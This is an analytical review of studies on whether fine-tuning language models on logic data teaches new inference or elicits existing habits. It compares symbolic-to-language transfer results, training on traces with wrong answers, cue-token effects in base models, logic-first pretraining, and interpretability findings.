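Nearly all the models that gained from logic training were pretrained on text containing a great deal of human reasoning. Logic data may therefore have improved their results on other tests either by teaching them to draw inferences they could not draw before or by eliciting habits they already had, such as working in steps, checking a result and ending with a clear answer.

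In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, rewards given at random or for format alone did not help. These controls do not show whether training built a new skill, because a reward for correct answers can also strengthen old habits.

The two explanations make different predictions about three kinds of training:

| Training | If logic data teaches inference | If it elicits old habits |
|---|---|---|
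| On traces with wrong reasoning | Little benefit, or harm | Some benefit, if the traces look like good reasoning |
| On traces from a weak teacher | Less benefit than from a strong teacher | The teacher's accuracy matters little |
| Of a model with no pretraining | A benefit is possible | No benefit, because there is nothing to elicit |

### Training on symbols, testing on ordinary language

In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a weak teacher and a strong one to train models on three kinds of symbolic task that require no world knowledge.

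The deduction task is a satisfiability problem, in which the model has to find truth values that make a propositional formula true. In the induction task, the model continues a series of numbers. For example, the series 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110 repeats the pattern of double, subtract 4, double, add 3, so the next number is 106. In the abduction task, the model works backwards from a goal. Given the rule "if M or L, then B", it has to find truth values for M and L that would make B true. The answer key for the printed example is odd, because one of the accepted solutions makes both M and L false.

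Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, wrote up to five solutions to each of about 16,000 training questions. The students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each student learned from one teacher's solutions, to either one kind of task or all three, by one of four methods:

- full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter
- LoRA
- up-scaling, which inserts new layers and trains only those
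- upcycling, which adds a second copy of one block in every other layer, and trains the copy and a router that chooses between the two blocks.

That makes 64 training runs. Cao and colleagues tested every trained model on five sets of questions in ordinary language: detective puzzles (True Detective), likely explanations of events (αNLI), reasons for the answers to pronoun puzzles (WinoWhy), claims from Twitter and Wikipedia (RECV), and FOLIO. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the five tests for the best of the four methods.

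| Student and teacher | Before | Deduction | Induction | Abduction | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Llama traces | 55.41 | 58.70 | 57.58 | 56.79 | 56.07 |
| Llama 8B, Qwen traces | 55.41 | 54.79 | 56.13 | 59.19 | 58.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, Llama traces | 68.42 | 70.14 | 69.49 | 69.34 | 69.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen traces | 68.42 | 70.97 | 70.55 | 67.23 | 68.77 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best, followed by induction and then abduction. Three of the four rows fit that order, but the row for the Llama student with Qwen traces shows the reverse.

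The ranking also depends on picking the best method after seeing the test scores. Averaged over all 16 runs for each kind of training, students score 60.0 per cent with deduction, 60.6 with induction, 60.4 with abduction and 61.1 with the mixture, compared with 61.9 for untrained students. Training raised a student's average in only 30 of the 64 runs, so the typical run made the student slightly worse.

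The gain of 14.60 points cited in the abstract is the largest of 320 comparisons (64 runs on five tests). It comes from WinoWhy, where the Llama student's score rose from 48.60 to 63.20 per cent after abduction training on Qwen's traces. WinoWhy requires a model to tell plausible reasons from wrong ones, so 48.60 per cent is probably close to guessing. Other runs lowered the same student's score to as little as 20.92 per cent, which suggests that the training often changed whether the model gave a usable answer.

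The Llama student got worse on the detective puzzles in 31 of its 32 runs. The FOLIO results are better evidence for deduction training, because Qwen3-8B improved in six of the eight runs that included it but in only five of the other 24.

### Did better logic carry the gain?

The Llama teacher was poor at the symbolic tasks. It solved 33 per cent of the deduction problems, while Qwen3-8B, one of its students, already solved 79.67 per cent. Cao and colleagues removed only very short responses, so about two thirds of the Llama deduction traces probably ended in a wrong answer. They explain that nobody can yet check the logic of written traces automatically. But a program could have checked the final answers by putting the proposed truth values into the formula.

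These traces made Qwen3-8B worse at symbolic reasoning in 43 of 48 comparisons. But its best average on the ordinary-language tests after this training was 70.14 per cent, almost as high as the 70.97 per cent it reached with traces from the much stronger Qwen teacher. The next table shows the deduction score and ordinary-language average for four of the runs with deduction training.

| Student and method | Teacher | Symbolic deduction | Ordinary-language average |
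|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, upcycling | Llama | 79.67 → 72.00 | 68.42 → 70.14 |
| Qwen3-8B, upcycling | Qwen | 79.67 → 92.00 | 68.42 → 70.97 |
| Llama 8B, up-scaling | Llama | 14.00 → 37.67 | 55.41 → 58.70 |
| Llama 8B, up-scaling | Qwen | 14.00 → 70.00 | 55.41 → 51.95 |

For Qwen3-8B, a 20-point difference in symbolic deduction came with a difference of less than one point in ordinary language. The Llama student's results were the opposite of what we would expect if training taught a new skill. All four of its deduction runs with Qwen traces left it better at symbolic deduction than any run with Llama traces, but all four lowered its ordinary-language average, while three of the four runs with Llama traces raised it.

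Most of the gain therefore cannot have come from skill at the symbolic task, as measured by correct answers. A student model might still have learned something useful, such as taking one condition at a time, without getting more formulas right. The deduction test also has only 100 problems, so the fall from 79.67 to 72.00 could be chance, although Qwen3-8B's other three deduction runs with Llama traces ended below 36 per cent.

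Cao and colleagues suggest that student models learn best from a teacher in their own model family because its style is closer to theirs. The results for deduction and induction fit this explanation, but for abduction both students did better with traces from the other family. The training method also mattered. With Llama traces, all four upcycling runs raised Qwen3-8B's average, while the 12 runs with other methods lowered it. Upcycling may do less damage because it keeps the original blocks unchanged and available.

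One printed solution shows how a model's answer can improve without its logic improving. A FOLIO question asks whether Bonnie often performs in school talent shows. According to the premises, people who perform are very engaged with school events, but engaged people need not perform. The untrained Llama model reverses this rule and wrongly answers "true". After deduction training with up-scaling, the model correctly answers "uncertain", and Cao and colleagues credit it with keeping to valid logic. But its solution makes the same reversal, stating that Bonnie must perform if she is engaged.

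The study compares its trained models only with untrained students and the teachers. It doesn't include a student trained on the same teachers' answers to non-logic questions, so the gains could also come from the teachers' style or the added parameters.

### Learning from traces with wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained models on solution traces for mathematics, programming and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, attempted each training problem 64 times. The researchers made one training set from its solutions with correct final answers and another from those with wrong answers, then compared both with solutions written by people.

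These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent. Each is the highest score at any point during training.

| Test | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP (programming) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | none available | 16 | 36 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers led to higher scores than training on correct human solutions on all three tests that allow the comparison. The advantage was only ten questions out of 500 on MATH, but it was large on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern on GSM8K, scoring 39 per cent after training on human solutions, 59 after solutions with wrong answers and 58 after solutions with correct ones.

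Two controls help to explain this. In one, the larger model reworded the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the reworded versions raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH from 17 to 20 per cent and a 9-billion-parameter version's score from 30 to 37. Since the mathematics was the same, wording closer to a model's own must make a solution easier to learn from, which favours the view that training elicits a skill the model already has.

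For the other control, the larger model wrote solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Chandra and colleagues mixed these with solutions that had correct answers. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH fell as the share of flawed solutions grew:

| Share of flawed solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 23 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

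Before any training, the model scored 12 per cent without examples in its prompt. Training only on flawed solutions therefore made it worse, even though these solutions were about as easy for it to predict as the good ones. The content of the steps matters, not only whether their style is familiar.

Whether the final answer is correct is a poor guide to that content. The researchers read ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers. Six of the wrong-answer solutions had only minor problems, while four of the correct-answer solutions had fundamental flaws. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six, if they must include English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The solution reaches the correct total of nine, but in two of its three cases it picks one further course from three when it should pick two. The total is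 still correct because there are three ways to do either.

So the weak Llama teacher's traces may also have contained many valid steps, and some of Cao and colleagues' gains could come from those. The Countdown results are a reason not to rely on this, because solutions with correct answers helped about twice as much there as those with wrong answers.

A benefit from bad traces also does not always mean elicitation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch, so they had no earlier habits to draw on. Some were trained on correct traces and others on traces unrelated to the problems they were paired with. Both groups did about equally well on new problems, and the models trained on unrelated traces did better on unfamiliar tasks. Writing intermediate text before the answer evidently helped, whatever the text meant. This differs from the result with flawed mathematics,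 perhaps because a pretrained model can understand a false formula and copy it, while a model trained from scratch has not seen the words used anywhere else.

### Two words that match reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence for elicitation comes from an experiment with no training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed the first two tokens of a model's answer and let the model write the rest. Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose training data is public, scored 42 per cent on MATH-500 without a fixed opening and 78 per cent when its answer began with a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 per cent. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72 to 87 per cent, about as high as reinforcement learning did.

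The researchers found these openings without looking at correct answers. They took the 20 openings the model was most likely to produce, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often.

The probability of a whole response is

P(opening, rest | problem) = P(opening | problem) × P(rest | problem, opening).

Reinforcement learning could improve either part, but in these experiments it mainly changed the opening. The probability of the chosen cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the trained and untrained models made similar predictions when given the same text. The untrained Olmo model was about as accurate as the trained one when it continued an opening the trained model had written.

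Longer answers do not explain the effect. Some other openings made Olmo's answers twice as long as "Okay" did, yet lowered its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues then traced the effect to the training data. "Okay" begins 83 per cent of the artificial reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training, a stage that follows the main part of pretraining. They reran a shortened version of this stage with every "okay" changed to "chicken". Answers that began with "Chicken" were then correct 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent after training on the original text. "Chicken" had become a signal to start reasoning, though the model still used the word for the bird in other contexts.

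The term "base model" can therefore be misleading. Olmo had already trained on many worked solutions before any reinforcement learning, so what the opening elicited came partly from that earlier training.

This matters for logic training because many of its largest gains in mathematics came from Qwen models. Reinforcement learning on puzzles may have trained these models to begin every answer in a way that leads to careful work. An untrained model given its best opening would be a stricter baseline for those studies than one that generates its own opening.

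But the explanation does not fit every model. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that FLD×2 improved both in logic and in other areas. They also tested reasoning only in mathematics and programming, and studied only reinforcement learning that started directly from a base model.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers a position between teaching new skills and eliciting existing ones. It used invented biographies to train models in two separate skills, recalling a fact from memory and using a new fact from the prompt. Some questions required both. After supervised fine-tuning on those questions, models reached 90 per cent accuracy on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18 per cent on new ones. Reinforcement learning taught models to combine the skills in new cases, but only if they had first learned each skill separately. If logic works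 the same way, reinforcement learning could teach a model that already knows modus ponens the new skill of organising a long proof.

### Logic before any language

Training a model from scratch rules out elicitation, because the model has no skills from pretraining to draw out. Gontier and colleagues had already trained tiny models this way to solve short puzzles about family relationships, so logic data can teach at least its own task. Whether it helps with other tasks is harder to test, because ordinary tests require a model that has been trained on language.

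Cheng and colleagues solved this problem in *Logic Before Language* by training a model on logic first and then on language. Their generator works backwards from a goal. For "Q or P", it might choose a rule that needs three premises: "if G then Q", "if F then P", and "G or F". It can then derive any of these from further premises. The 254-million-parameter model takes the premises, the steps so far and the goal as input, all in symbols, and learns to write the next step. The generator also renames the symbols in copies of each proof so the model cannot rely on particular letters.

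After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, the researchers kept the trained inner layers but replaced the input and output layers for symbols with new, random ones for English. The model then trained on web text, as did the comparison models, which had first trained on an equal amount of other artificial data or on none.

| First stage | Accuracy on 17 language tasks (%) | Perplexity | Accuracy lost after removing 40% of weights (%) |
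|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 11.183 | 24.7 |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8 | 11.088 | 31.6 |
| Nested brackets | 80.3 | 11.074 | 22.0 |
| Logical derivations | 87.4 | 11.074 | 14.4 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of new text, so lower is better. Training on logic lowered perplexity no more than training on brackets did, and both lowered it by only about 1 per cent compared with neither. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, all four models scored similarly. Logic training did better on the 17 tasks and in the last column, which gives the relative fall in accuracy when the researchers set the least important 40 per cent of the weights to zero.

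The logic-trained model also kept a different internal structure throughout its language training. Its activations varied along fewer directions, and its middle layers differed most from those of the model trained without artificial data. No earlier ability can explain this lasting effect of training on derivations.

What the model gained is less clear. The 17 tasks do not test deduction, their selection favoured models trained first on artificial data, and each row of the table comes from a single full training run. The result shows that an untrained network can learn something useful from logic data, but not that it learns skill at inference, or that fine-tuning an already trained model on logic has the same effect.

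Data without inference rules can also help. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data generated by simple algorithms and formal languages. This data made up only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training data, yet the models did significantly better on ordinary text, code and informal mathematics than models trained without it.

### What changes inside the model

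If fine-tuning only elicits existing abilities, the trained model should rely on internal features that the base model already had. Several studies of general reasoning models partly support this. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites work in which rank-1 LoRA recovered 73 to 90 per cent of a reasoning model's performance. Rank-1 LoRA makes the smallest possible correction to each matrix, so it has little room to add new knowledge.

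*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. It found a direction in the base model's activations that is associated with backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's did nothing. The reasoning model had learned a new use for a feature that the base model already had.

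Other studies found larger changes. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) examined five mathematics tasks that models initially did badly on. Fine-tuning produced new circuits, mostly by changing the connections between existing components. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports that reasoning models move between internal states in a more differentiated pattern than base models. It also reports that transplanting this pattern into base models improved their answers to hard problems.

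Unlike these four studies, the FineLogic study, *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, isolates logic training. It tested whether a classifier could use a model's activations to identify which of six candidates were possible next steps. After the models were trained on English proofs, the classifier's score rose from 32.0 to 51.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 43.3 to 44.3 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The percentages are consistent with a test of 97 problems. If that is the test size, Llama's gain is about 2.8 standard errors and Qwen's is one problem.

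Another classifier had to separate necessary facts from redundant ones. Its score for Llama did not change after Llama was trained on English proofs. The score rose from 9.9 to 18.5 per cent after training on symbols without definitions, but with so few problems, the increase could be due to chance.

The Llama result suggests that training on proofs made information about the next step easier for a classifier to find in the activations. Qwen's higher starting score is consistent with it having less to learn. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses, so the result cannot show that the change in the activations caused the better proofs.

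*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cause it to favour the right premise or rule. The researchers altered a problem so that the model no longer did so. They then copied in the activity of 30 of its 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between words) from a run on the original problem. This restored nearly all of the model's preference. Running the same test before and after training on proofs would show whether the training strengthens heads that already did this work or makes other heads do it.
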